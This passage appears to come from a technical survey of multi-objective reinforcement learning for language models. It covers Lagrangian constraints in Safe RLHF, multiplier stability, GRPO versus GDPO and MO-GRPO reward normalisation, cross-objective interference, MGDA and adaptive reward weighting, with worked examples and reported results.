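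A compromise is to limit how often violations happen. Allowing brevity below 0.4 in at most 10% of responses leads to A 10% of the time and B otherwise, with an average correctness of 0.45. This is also a constraint on an average, but it averages a yes-or-no flag for each response, so a very short response cannot make up for a long one.

The standard way to train with an average constraint introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price for violating the limit:

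min_{λ ≥ 0} max_π [ V_correctness + λ (V_brevity − 0.4) ]

For a fixed λ, the policy maximises a weighted sum with weights of 1 and λ. A then scores 0.9 − 0.3λ and C scores 0.1 + 0.5λ, which are equal at λ = 1. The policy chooses A when λ is below 1, violating the limit, and C when λ is above 1, making it briefer than necessary. At λ = 1 both score 0.6, the correctness found above. This multiplier is also the rate at which correctness rises as the limit is relaxed, so relaxing the limit by 0.01 would add 0.01 to correctness.

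Training enforces a constraint on an average by optimizing a weighted sum whose weights change until the limit holds. It usually alternates between updating the policy for a few steps on the current weighted sum and adjusting λ, which rises if the average violates the limit and falls if the average is within it. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) divides the combined loss by 1 + λ, so the two weights become 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ) and always sum to 1.

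### Safe RLHF

The best-known application to language models is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses on each criterion independently and marked each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. Agreement between workers was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

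The cost model learns from the rankings which of two responses is more harmful, but rankings alone leave its zero point arbitrary. The safe-or-unsafe labels fix the zero point by training the model to give unsafe responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. A limit of zero therefore corresponds to the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

Dai and colleagues start with the constraint that every response should have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible response, so they limit the average cost instead. They make the limit stricter with a margin d, requiring the average cost plus d to be at most zero. Limiting the average has the same weakness as in the brevity example. If 60% of responses have a cost of −2 and 40% have a cost of +3, the average is zero, so the policy meets the limit at d = 0 even though 40% of its responses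 are harmful.

Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, went through three rounds of training, and the share of its responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. Each round used new preference data, and the second and third added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, so the constraint accounts for only part of the improvement.

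A comparison with fixed weights better isolates the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained with the reward minus ν times the cost, for seven fixed values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one objective at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier that changed during training.

A fixed weight can still reach the same policy if there is a KL penalty and the policy can represent every distribution. The constrained optimum is then also the unique optimum for one fixed weight, the final value of λ. The advantage must therefore come from the gaps between the seven values or from how the weight changes during training. Finding the right weight automatically is still useful, since each fixed value requires its own training run.

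### Keeping the multiplier stable

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also read images, updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ J_C

Here J_C is a moving average of the cost relative to the limit, and α is a step size. With λ = 1, α = 0.1 and J_C = 0.5, the multiplier rises to 1.05. The logarithm keeps λ positive.

Updates of this kind can circle the solution without converging. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with the game min_y max_x xy, whose solution is (0, 0). If both players take gradient steps of size α, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). At α = 0.1 the distance grows by only about 0.5% per step, but after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times larger. In better-behaved problems the average of all the iterates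 still converges, but this doesn't help developers much because they deploy the last model rather than an average.

Two established methods avoid this problem. The first trains the policy almost to its optimum before each change in λ, which takes a lot of compute. The second uses the closed-form expression for the best policy under a KL penalty to compute λ in advance, and then trains once. That expression assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, which may not be true of a real network.

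Li and colleagues instead make each update anticipate the next one. In their implementation, the multiplier follows 2g_t − g_{t−1} instead of the latest gradient g_t, which damps the circling. They test the full method on a problem with two responses, one of which earns a reward of 1 but may be written at most 30% of the time. Ordinary updates keep oscillating on this problem, while the anticipatory updates converge. They prove that the method converges to the exact solution for unrestricted policies and to a region around it for neural networks.

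On Alpaca-7B, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, anticipation gave higher scores for both helpfulness and safety than ordinary updates. The step sizes were deliberately set large enough to destabilise ordinary training, so the size of the benefit at normal settings is unknown. The experiment also used standard PPO for the policy and anticipated only the multiplier's gradient, so it tested a simpler algorithm than the one in the proofs.

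### Other uses and stricter limits

Constraints can also prevent over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method first finds the reward model score beyond which further increases stop improving true quality, as measured by a more trusted evaluator. Training then aims for that score instead of the maximum. The original method keeps the multipliers between −1 and 1 with a smooth squashing function. The 2025 paper replaced this function with clipping because it made the multipliers slow to fall once the policy met its constraints.

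Later methods change either the constraint or when it is applied. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) moves the trade-off between reward and cost to decoding and leaves the model frozen. It also describes several methods related to Safe RLHF, including SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training on preferences. Another, HC-RLHF, replaces the limit on expected cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, because a limited sample can make an unsafe policy look safe.

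RAD, a method from 2026, compares whole distributions of cost. The simplest condition of this type is first-order stochastic dominance, under which the new policy must not exceed any given cost more often than the old policy does. The 62.5% mixture would fail this condition if it were applied to brevity, because brevity is as low as 0.1 in 62.5% of that policy's responses, compared with 25% of the original policy's.

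*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty in place of the moving multiplier. Such a penalty can enforce a limit on each response if it ignores any surplus. In the running example, the reward could be

correctness − κ × max(0, 0.4 − brevity)

A then scores 0.9 − 0.3κ and B scores 0.4, so B has the highest score once κ exceeds about 1.67. C scores 0.1 at any κ because being far below the length limit adds nothing to its score. The Lagrangian term lacks this cutoff, so C's unused length can offset A's violations.

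## How several rewards enter the policy update

A developer who has chosen weights for several rewards still has to decide when to normalise the rewards. GRPO normalises by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The developer can apply this to the weighted total, or to each reward separately before adding them. This choice can change how the same responses are ranked.

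### Adding first

For one prompt with G responses, let r_{i,j} be the score of response j on objective i, and let R_j = Σ_i w_i r_{i,j} be its weighted total. GRPO's advantage is

A_j = (R_j − mean(R)) / std(R)

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the G responses. In the running example, with both weights at 1, the totals of A, B, C and D are 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation 0.166, so the advantages are +0.90, −0.30, +0.90 and −1.51. Dividing by std(R) multiplies every advantage for a prompt by the same number, so it leaves the balance between the rewards unchanged.

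In the NVIDIA paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that this procedure loses information. Their smallest example has two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071 (they divide the squared deviations by G − 1), which gives advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071. Totals of 0 and 2, or of 1 and 2, give the same advantages. A response that earns both rewards when the other earns neither therefore gets no stronger an update than one that wins by a single reward.

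### Normalising first

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, standardises each reward within the group and adds the results:

A_j = Σ_i w_i (r_{i,j} − μ_i) / σ_i

Here μ_i and σ_i are the group's mean and standard deviation on objective i. A reward contributes nothing when all responses tie on it. The table compares three ways of computing the second response's advantage in the two-response case. The first response's advantage is the negative of the second's.

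| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the standard deviation | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.7071 | 0.5 | 0.7071 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.7071 | 0.5 | 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.7071 | 1 | 1.4142 |
| Equal totals | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GDPO then standardises these advantages again over the whole batch, so adding more rewards does not enlarge the update. Each group's advantages already average to zero, so this step changes only their scale. Training occasionally failed to converge without this step.

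The example is a weak argument for separate normalisation because every entry in the GDPO column is 1.41 times the entry to its left, so dropping the standard deviation separates the cases just as well. The two methods diverge only in larger groups, where Liu and colleagues count how many distinct advantages each can produce and find many more for GDPO. A higher count does not necessarily make a method better. Weights of 1 and 1.01 would also add distinct advantages, by separating a response that passes only the first test from one that passes only the second, but a developer who values the tests equally wants those two responses to tie.

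The paper's claim that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in its three-response example is mistaken. The first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1 and GRPO makes no update. GDPO standardises each reward separately, which gives (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), and with equal weights these cancel.

### A weighted sum whose weights vary by prompt

Multiplying out GDPO's formula gives

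A_j = Σ_i (w_i / σ_i) r_{i,j} − Σ_i (w_i / σ_i) μ_i

The second sum is the same for every response to the prompt, so it acts as a baseline. GDPO therefore still uses a weighted sum of the rewards, but its effective weights are w_i/σ_i, and σ_i depends on the prompt and the current policy.

In the running example, correctness and brevity have the same standard deviation, 0.295, so GDPO ranks the responses as GRPO does. Suppose a second prompt has the same correctness scores but brevity scores of 0.46, 0.49, 0.54 and 0.48, which have a tenth of the standard deviation. GRPO ranks A well above C, with totals of 1.36 and 0.64. Under GDPO, A and C tie, because a loss of 0.08 in brevity now cancels a gain of 0.8 in correctness, whereas on the first prompt it took a loss of 0.8 to cancel the same gain.

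For yes-or-no rewards one can write down what GDPO maximises. If a share p_i of the responses to a prompt passes test i, then σ_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)). In a large group, the expected update for that prompt is Σ_i w_i ∇p_i / √(p_i(1 − p_i)), up to the batch-wide scale, and this is the gradient of

Σ_i w_i × 2 arcsin(√p_i)

The function is steep near 0 and near 1, so raising the share of responses within a length limit from 98% to 100% counts exactly as much as raising the share of correct responses from 50% to 64%. A developer with a hard length limit might accept that trade-off, but few developers who set both weights to 1 would expect it.

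The steepness also affects how two individual responses compare. Suppose five of ten responses are correct and nine are short enough. A correct response that is too long gets 1 − 3 = −2, while a wrong one that is short enough gets −1 + 0.33 = −0.67. If instead one response in ten is correct and half are short enough, the correct but long response gets +2 and the wrong but short one gets +0.67. GRPO with equal weights scores the two responses equally in both cases. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, give a similar example, in which a nearly perfect format score puts a less correct response ahead under GDPO. Their method shrinks a reward's weight as its batch average nears the maximum. It beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per setting.

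Dividing by σ_i discards the meaning of a score's unit when that meaning is fixed. On an ordinary reward model, a one-point difference between responses implies the same odds of being preferred on every prompt. After the division, responses that differ by a tenth of a point can get the same advantages as responses that differ by five. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, a 2025 paper on training robots with several rewards, avoids this step for that reason. It centres each reward's advantages and then divides all of them by the standard deviation of their sum, which keeps the ratios between rewards.

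Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that this division raises the minimum error of a prompt's gradient estimate in inverse proportion to the variance of the prompt's rewards. If a judge's brevity scores for a prompt differ only through random error, GDPO enlarges that error until it counts as much as real differences in correctness. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the same point about single rewards. Removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses when a reward model gave the scores, but had little effect when the scores were sparse and free of noise.

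The best argument for dividing by the standard deviation is about step size, not the balance between rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that a prompt's reward variance indicates how sharply its gradient can change, so the division shortens the step where the gradient can change most. Under the paper's assumptions, this speeds up convergence, and in tests on mathematics the benefit was strongest in the middle of training. This argument supports one divisor per prompt, which GRPO already has, but not a separate divisor for each reward.

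### The reward with the largest variance dominates

The case for separate divisors comes from Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*. Their advantage is GDPO's formula with equal weights and without the final batch step. They start from a theorem about GRPO: in a large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

(σ_i² + X_i) / (σ σ_i)

where σ is the standard deviation of the total and X_i is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this reduces to σ_i/σ. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, σ is √1.01, or about 1.005, so the correlations are about 0.995 and 0.10. The update then follows the first reward almost alone.

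When developers normalise K uncorrelated rewards separately, each reward has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. Correlated rewards can still count unequally. If developers normalise correctness, an exact copy of correctness, and an unrelated brevity score, their correlations with the advantage are 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45, because correctness is still counted twice.

If the responses to a prompt really differ little in brevity, a low correlation is reasonable, because choosing among them has little effect on brevity. A low correlation is a problem when the spread merely reflects the scorer's arbitrary choice of units. That choice doesn't affect MO-GRPO's advantages.

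Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a simulated choice among 50 actions with three rewards. The same action is best on average for all three rewards, but their noise has standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. The test suits MO-GRPO unusually well because the reward with the largest variance is also the least informative.

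Translation is a more realistic test. The models translated English into Japanese or Chinese and received one reward for accuracy, from the learned metric BLEURT, and another for readability. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, then compared the translations with those of the untrained model. The table gives win rates in percent, where 50 means no improvement.

| Model and target language | GRPO | GRPO without the standard deviation | MO-GRPO |
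|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0 | 68.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0 | 69.6 | 88.8 |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6 | 42.6 | 68.8 |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9 | 62.4 | 68.1 |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2 | 28.3 | 71.7 |

Readability varied more than accuracy, and GRPO improved readability while reducing accuracy. For Llama on the Japanese task, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy, measured by BLEURT, fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model rewrote an English sentence in simpler English instead of translating it, and the output scored 0.99 for readability. On the Chinese task, 68.7% of the model's outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

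Two details weaken the result. Qwen's win rate was 88.8% even though one of its two rewards stayed at 0.67 and the other rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, so the judge must have responded to something that neither reward measures. Also, correcting the reward with a large penalty for output in the wrong language closed most of the gap between GRPO and MO-GRPO. Non-Chinese output after GRPO fell to 1.2%, and Llama's win rates were 71.5% with GRPO and 74.0% with MO-GRPO.

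Ichihara and colleagues also tried normalising each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated once on older translation data. Readability no longer improved at the expense of accuracy, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better than this. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. Fixed scales also keep the developer's weights the same on every prompt. However, they require a preliminary pass over the data, and Ichihara and colleagues warn that the statistics differ between domains, which can make learning unstable.

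In their test on general instructions, a reward model that tends to favour long responses competed with a reward for staying close to a reference length:

| Method | Reward model, Qwen | Length score, Qwen | Reward model, Llama | Length score, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.55 | 0.42 | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 6.24 | 0.34 | 5.90 | 0.34 |
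| MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 | 5.28 | 0.42 |

Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the starting model as the right outcome when two important rewards conflict. However, a method that had learned nothing would produce the same outcome. When two standardised rewards are almost exact opposites, their sum is close to zero for every response, so the model has little to learn from.

### GDPO on tool calls and mathematics

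Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using 4,000 examples, four responses per question and 100 training steps. Each response received a reward of 0 or 1 for format and a reward between −3 and 3 for the correctness of the call. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs on BFCL-v3, a version of the tool-use benchmark mentioned earlier.

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B | Correct format, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B | Correct format, 3B |
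|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9 | 4.7 | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 | – | – |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO's lead is modest, but it appears in both models and is based on repeated runs. The zero shows that, without the standard deviation, the 1.5B model learned to choose correct calls but never learned the format. The ranges of the two rewards may explain this. When four responses differ only in format, their raw advantages are below 1, whereas differences in correctness can produce advantages several times as large. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which brings the advantages in both kinds of group to the same scale. Scaling the correctness reward to run from 0 to 1 would be a simpler way to reduce the mismatch.

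The mathematics experiment gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a separate reward of 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Three models were trained for 500 steps with 16 responses per problem. At test time they could write up to 32,000 tokens. The second figure in each cell below is the share of responses that exceeded 4,000 tokens. The test problems come from AIME, where the untrained models exceeded the 4,000-token limit more often than on the other four test sets.

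| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% correct, 91.5% too long | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% correct, 85.6% too long | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% correct, 71.3% too long | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

Both methods left all three models less accurate on AIME than before training. With GDPO, the smallest model was nearly as accurate as before, but Qwen still lost almost seven points. The models lost accuracy in exchange for much shorter answers, whereas the untrained models had not been rewarded for keeping to the length limit.

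GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons across the five test sets and three models, less accurate in four, and tied in one. It was more accurate in all five comparisons with the 1.5B model, so the results for the larger models were split almost evenly. On MATH, for instance, GRPO scored 94.1% and GDPO 93.9% with the 7B model, while both scored 93.9% with Qwen, down from 94.6% before training.

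GDPO did better on length in all fifteen cases, and the arcsine formula may explain why. Both methods reached almost full length reward within about 100 steps, after which violations were rare. When one of 16 responses violates the length limit, GDPO's separate normalisation gives that response a length score of about −3.9 (dividing the squared deviations by G), however much correctness varies. Under GRPO, the same violation only takes one point off a total reward that also varies with correctness.

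On programming problems with two rewards, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points over GRPO on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about level, and GRPO was marginally ahead on two benchmarks, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on all four.

### Changing a weight and gating a reward

When length counts too much, the natural response is to lower its weight. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7B model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a gated reward, which gives credit for a short response only if the answer is correct. Each cell gives, in percent, the average accuracy over the five test sets and then the average share of responses over the length limit. The untrained model's figures are 68.0 and 54.2.

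| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3, 0.9 | 68.8, 0.2 | 68.3, 10.7 | 70.4, 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 67.8, 1.0 | 68.7, 0.5 | 70.0, 14.6 | 70.4, 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 68.7, 0.9 | 68.6, 0.5 | 70.4, 17.1 | 70.8, 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 68.8, 2.1 | 69.3, 1.6 | 70.6, 20.2 | 71.2, 13.8 |

Without the gate, halving the weight on the length reward changed almost nothing. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning the easier reward first, whatever its weight. A second reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. When all the responses to a prompt are wrong and differ only in length, that standard deviation is the length weight times the standard deviation of the length reward. The weight therefore cancels, and a weight of 0.01 would push towards short wrong answers as hard as a weight of 1. GDPO keeps the weight in such groups,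 but halving it had just as little effect with GDPO, so the cancellation cannot be the whole explanation.

With the gate, wrong answers earn no reward for brevity, and a group with only wrong answers contributes nothing to the policy update. Lowering the weight on the length reward now steadily relaxed the length limit. Accuracy also rose, except at a weight of 1 under GRPO, which produced ten times as many overlong responses. On AIME, gated GDPO reached 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training.

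The gate also removes the main objection to GDPO's shifting weights. Without the gate, a response can be correct but long, with rewards (1, 0), or wrong but short, with rewards (0, 1), and the effective weights decide which ranks higher. The gate turns the second vector into (0, 0), so the only possible vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and each dominates the one before it. Any positive weights rank them in this order, so normalisation can change the size of an advantage but cannot rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

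Changing a weight can work without such a gate when neither reward is easy to maximize. In *DECOMPOSER*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used GDPO to train models that turn music files into short programs. One reward measured how faithfully the program reproduced the notes, and the other was the share of 12 readability checks that it passed. A program that failed to run received a penalty on both. They kept the weight on faithfulness at 1. As they raised the weight on readability from zero, the model moved from note-by-note transcription towards compact, editable code, but its programs became somewhat less faithful. They settled on a readability weight of 0.5.

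### Independent tests of GDPO

Other groups have compared GDPO with GRPO, with mixed results. The largest difference is in image captioning. In the Apple paper *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 3B model for accuracy, coverage of a reference caption and good prose. GRPO, which adds the rewards before normalising, lowered the model's score on DCScore, a measure of accuracy and completeness, from 43.3 before training to 38.0. GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, raised it to 52.0. Captions shrank from about 131 words to 96 with GRPO and grew to 203 with GDPO, so the model trained with GRPO may have learned to avoid mistakes by saying less.

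*Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar contrast with a 1.5B model that learns partly from its own certainty. The model held its best accuracy to the end of training with separate normalisation, but its accuracy peaked early and then declined with a single normalisation. GDPO also did better than GRPO in the dementia-care experiment by Song and colleagues.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, found much less. They trained four sizes of a Qwen coding model on seven rewards, from valid syntax to running speed, and tested the models on four sets of programming problems. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

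| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GRPO and GDPO perform about equally on models up to 3B parameters. At 7B, GDPO leads by 1.6 points, and GRPO falls slightly below the untrained model. Several of these rewards depend on one another, since code has to compile before it can run and run before it can pass a test. The order of normalisation therefore makes less difference.

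CorrGRPO, Hu and colleagues' method, did best at every size. It keeps GRPO's weighted total but replaces the standard deviation with the square root of the sum of all correlations between the rewards. It therefore ranks the responses to each prompt exactly as GRPO does, so its gain must come from the size of the updates and the balance between prompts. With only one reward, the new divisor equals 1, which is the same as omitting the standard deviation. The coding experiment does not compare CorrGRPO with GRPO without the standard deviation, so it does not show how much the correlations add.

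The clearest negative result comes from the run logs in *What Broke & Why*, where none of four GDPO variants beat a single reward that counted the secondary objectives only for correct answers. One variant was unstable and another ran out of memory, so these are not four clean tests of normalisation. The guide attributes the failure of the plain version, which had five rewards, to dilution of the correctness signal. This is consistent with the theorem from MO-GRPO, which implies that each of five uncorrelated rewards has a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage, however important it is.

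## When training on one objective harms another

Training on combined rewards can improve some objectives while making another worse, even when the rewards are weighted and normalised. Lu and Jiang (2026) call this cross-objective interference in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They derive a formula for when it happens and compare nine algorithms that combine rewards in different ways.

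### The covariance law

Suppose each response y has a combined score s(y), such as a weighted sum. Lu and Jiang consider one step that maximises the expected score minus a KL penalty for leaving the current policy p. The penalty's coefficient is 1/η, so η acts as a step size. This is the KL-penalised problem from earlier sections with the current policy as the reference, and its solution is

p⁺(y) = p(y) exp(η s(y)) / Z

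When η is small, exp(η s) is close to 1 + η s, and Z is close to 1 + η s̄, where s̄ is the average score. Dividing one by the other gives

p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) [1 + η (s(y) − s̄)]

Multiplying by the reward r_m for objective m and adding up over responses gives the change in that objective's average:

E⁺[r_m] − E[r_m] ≈ η Σ_y p(y) r_m(y) (s(y) − s̄) = η Cov(r_m, s)

The error is of order η². An objective therefore rises if responses with a higher combined score tend to do better on it, and falls if they tend to do worse. With many prompts, the change depends on the covariance averaged over prompts. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

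Cov(r_m, s) = w_m Var(r_m) + Σ_{j≠m} w_j Cov(r_m, r_j)

The first part is never negative. The objective falls when negative covariances with the other rewards outweigh it.

In the running example under uniform sampling, correctness and brevity each have a variance of 0.0869, and their covariance is −0.0731. The change per unit of η is then:

| Weight on correctness | Change in correctness | Change in brevity |
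|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.0251 | +0.0389 |
| 0.5 | +0.0069 | +0.0069 |
| 0.7 | +0.0389 | −0.0251 |

Both objectives improve only if the weight on correctness is between about 0.46 and 0.54. The approximation is good for small steps. At a weight of 0.7 and η = 0.1, it gives changes of +0.0039 and −0.0025, which match the exact changes to four decimal places.

The covariance depends on the current policy, so its sign can change during training even if the weights stay fixed. With weights of 0.52 on correctness and 0.48 on brevity, brevity at first rises from 0.425 to about 0.43, because the model writes D less often. Once the model mostly writes A or C, any further increase in A's probability lowers C's, and brevity falls towards 0.1.

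A small covariance can also mean that little is left to learn. If the model writes only A and C, and A's share is q, the covariance of correctness with the score is q(1 − q) × 0.8 × (s_A − s_C), which approaches zero as the model settles on either response. Lu and Jiang found this pattern on GSM8K, where the covariance of accuracy averaged 0.057 while accuracy was rising and 0.009 after it levelled off.

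PPO and GRPO also clip their updates. Lu and Jiang prove that clipping cannot reverse an objective's improvement if the part of the update it removes is small enough relative to that improvement.

### Minimum-norm updates

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), from Désidéri, chooses an update that should harm no objective:

1. Compute the gradient g_i of the expected reward for each objective.
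2. Find non-negative weights, summing to 1, that make the combined gradient d = Σ_i w_i g_i as short as possible.
3. Move the parameters a small step along d.

This works because, among all weighted averages of the gradients, d is the closest to the origin. Moving d towards any g_i cannot bring it closer to the origin, so d · (g_i − d) ≥ 0, and therefore d · g_i ≥ ‖d‖². Every objective thus improves to first order unless d is zero. If d is zero, the parameters are at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step improves every objective.

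For two objectives, the weight on the first is

w₁ = g₂ · (g₂ − g₁) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the running example, with one adjustable logit per response and uniform sampling, the weights are equal. If brevity ran from 0 to 10, MGDA would give correctness a weight of 0.92 and brevity 0.08, which mostly cancels the change of units.

MGDA gives nearly all the weight to an objective whose gradient is very small, either because the model has already learned it or because the model almost never earns the reward. The combined update then nearly vanishes, even if the other objectives could still improve a lot. MGDA also needs a separate backward pass through the model for every objective.

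PAMA, a method by He and Maghsudi, reduces computation by solving a minimum-norm problem on rewards instead of gradients. In the simplest case, each objective has one number a_i, and the method minimises (Σ_i w_i a_i)², which has a closed-form solution. If all the numbers are positive, the smallest gets all the weight. If some are positive and others negative, some choice of weights makes the sum zero. The calculation takes almost no time however large the model is, but an objective with a weak signal can still stop the update.

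### Weights that change during training

In their 2025 paper on dynamic reward weighting, Lu and colleagues propose two ways to adapt the training signal as a model learns. One uses hypervolume. After each update, the software measures the model's average rewards on validation problems and calculates how much they add to the hypervolume of the best results so far. It then multiplies every combined reward in the next step by

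0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)

where ΔHV is the added hypervolume. The factor is 0.5 when the model has made no new progress and approaches 2 when it has made a great deal.

This factor multiplies the whole weighted sum, so it does not change the balance between objectives. It works more like a variable learning rate, and in GRPO normalisation cancels even that effect.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and half the weight on accuracy, the hypervolume factor raised average accuracy from 78.9% to 80.5% and slightly improved the other two objectives. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8% when they added the factor. The GRPO runs with and without the factor differed by similar amounts. In one setting, accuracy was 83.2% without it and 85.0% with it. If GRPO divided by the standard deviation of the rewards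 as usual, these differences must come from something other than the factor, such as variation between runs.

Their other method does change the weights. It computes a gradient for each objective and gives more weight to objectives whose gradients align with the overall direction of improvement. This can have the opposite effect to MGDA. If brevity is scored from 0 to 10, its gradient makes up most of the total, so the method shifts weight from correctness to brevity. On Qwen3-8B with GRPO, Lu and colleagues report results that dominate those of three fixed-weight baselines.

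He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, avoid the extra gradients. They argue that a reward that the model has nearly mastered mostly adds noise, and they measure how much a reward can still teach by its coefficient of variation:

CV_k = standard deviation of reward k / mean of reward k

SAW weights each reward by its share of the total CV in the batch. It applies these weights to the rewards in GRPO, or to the separately normalised advantages in GDPO. If a fraction p of responses earn a yes-or-no reward, its CV is √((1 − p)/p). With two such rewards, one earned by 10% of responses and the other by 90%, the CVs are 3 and 0.33, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

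This rule suits formatting better than safety. If 99% of responses earn a safety reward, its CV is about 0.1, so it gets little weight even if the remaining 1% do serious harm. Developers can offset this by multiplying in fixed priority weights. Adding a positive constant to a reward also raises its mean and so lowers its CV, even though the responses rank the same as before.

He and colleagues compared SAW against equal weights and the gradient-based method on tool calling. The table shows overall accuracy on BFCL-v4, in percent, and the extra time per training step.

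| Weighting | GRPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 3B | GDPO, 1.5B | GDPO, 3B | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 32.55 | 36.27 | 33.82 | 35.58 | – |
| Gradient-based | 33.41 | 35.60 | 33.93 | 36.43 | 159–189% |
| SAW | 33.53 | 36.35 | 34.02 | 36.62 | 1–3% |

SAW scores highest in every column, but its lead over equal weights ranges from 0.08 to 1.04 points. The scores are averages over four rounds of testing, so they don't account for variation between training runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, SAW raised the combined score for quality and conciseness under GRPO from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20, with the same judge model in training and testing. SAW's time saving over gradient-based weighting is much clearer than any gain in accuracy.

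### Ranking trajectories by dominance

Li and colleagues replace the weighted sum with Pareto ranks in ParetoPO, which trains agents to answer correctly with few tool calls. Training begins with a smoothed version of the hypervolume factor and then switches to ranks. Within a group of trajectories for the same prompt, rank 1 contains those that no other trajectory dominates, rank 2 those that only rank-1 trajectories dominate, and so on. The advantage of a trajectory with rank ρ is

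A = N − ρ + 1 + β (r̂ − 0.5)

where N is the number of ranks and r̂ is the trajectory's weighted reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its rank. Since β is at most 1, a trajectory never gets a higher advantage than one with a better rank.

In the running example, A, B and C have rank 1 and D has rank 2. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and β = 1, A has an advantage of 2.5, B has 1.5, C has 1.61 and D has 1. Ranking keeps B ahead of D, but the weights still determine the order of A, B and C.

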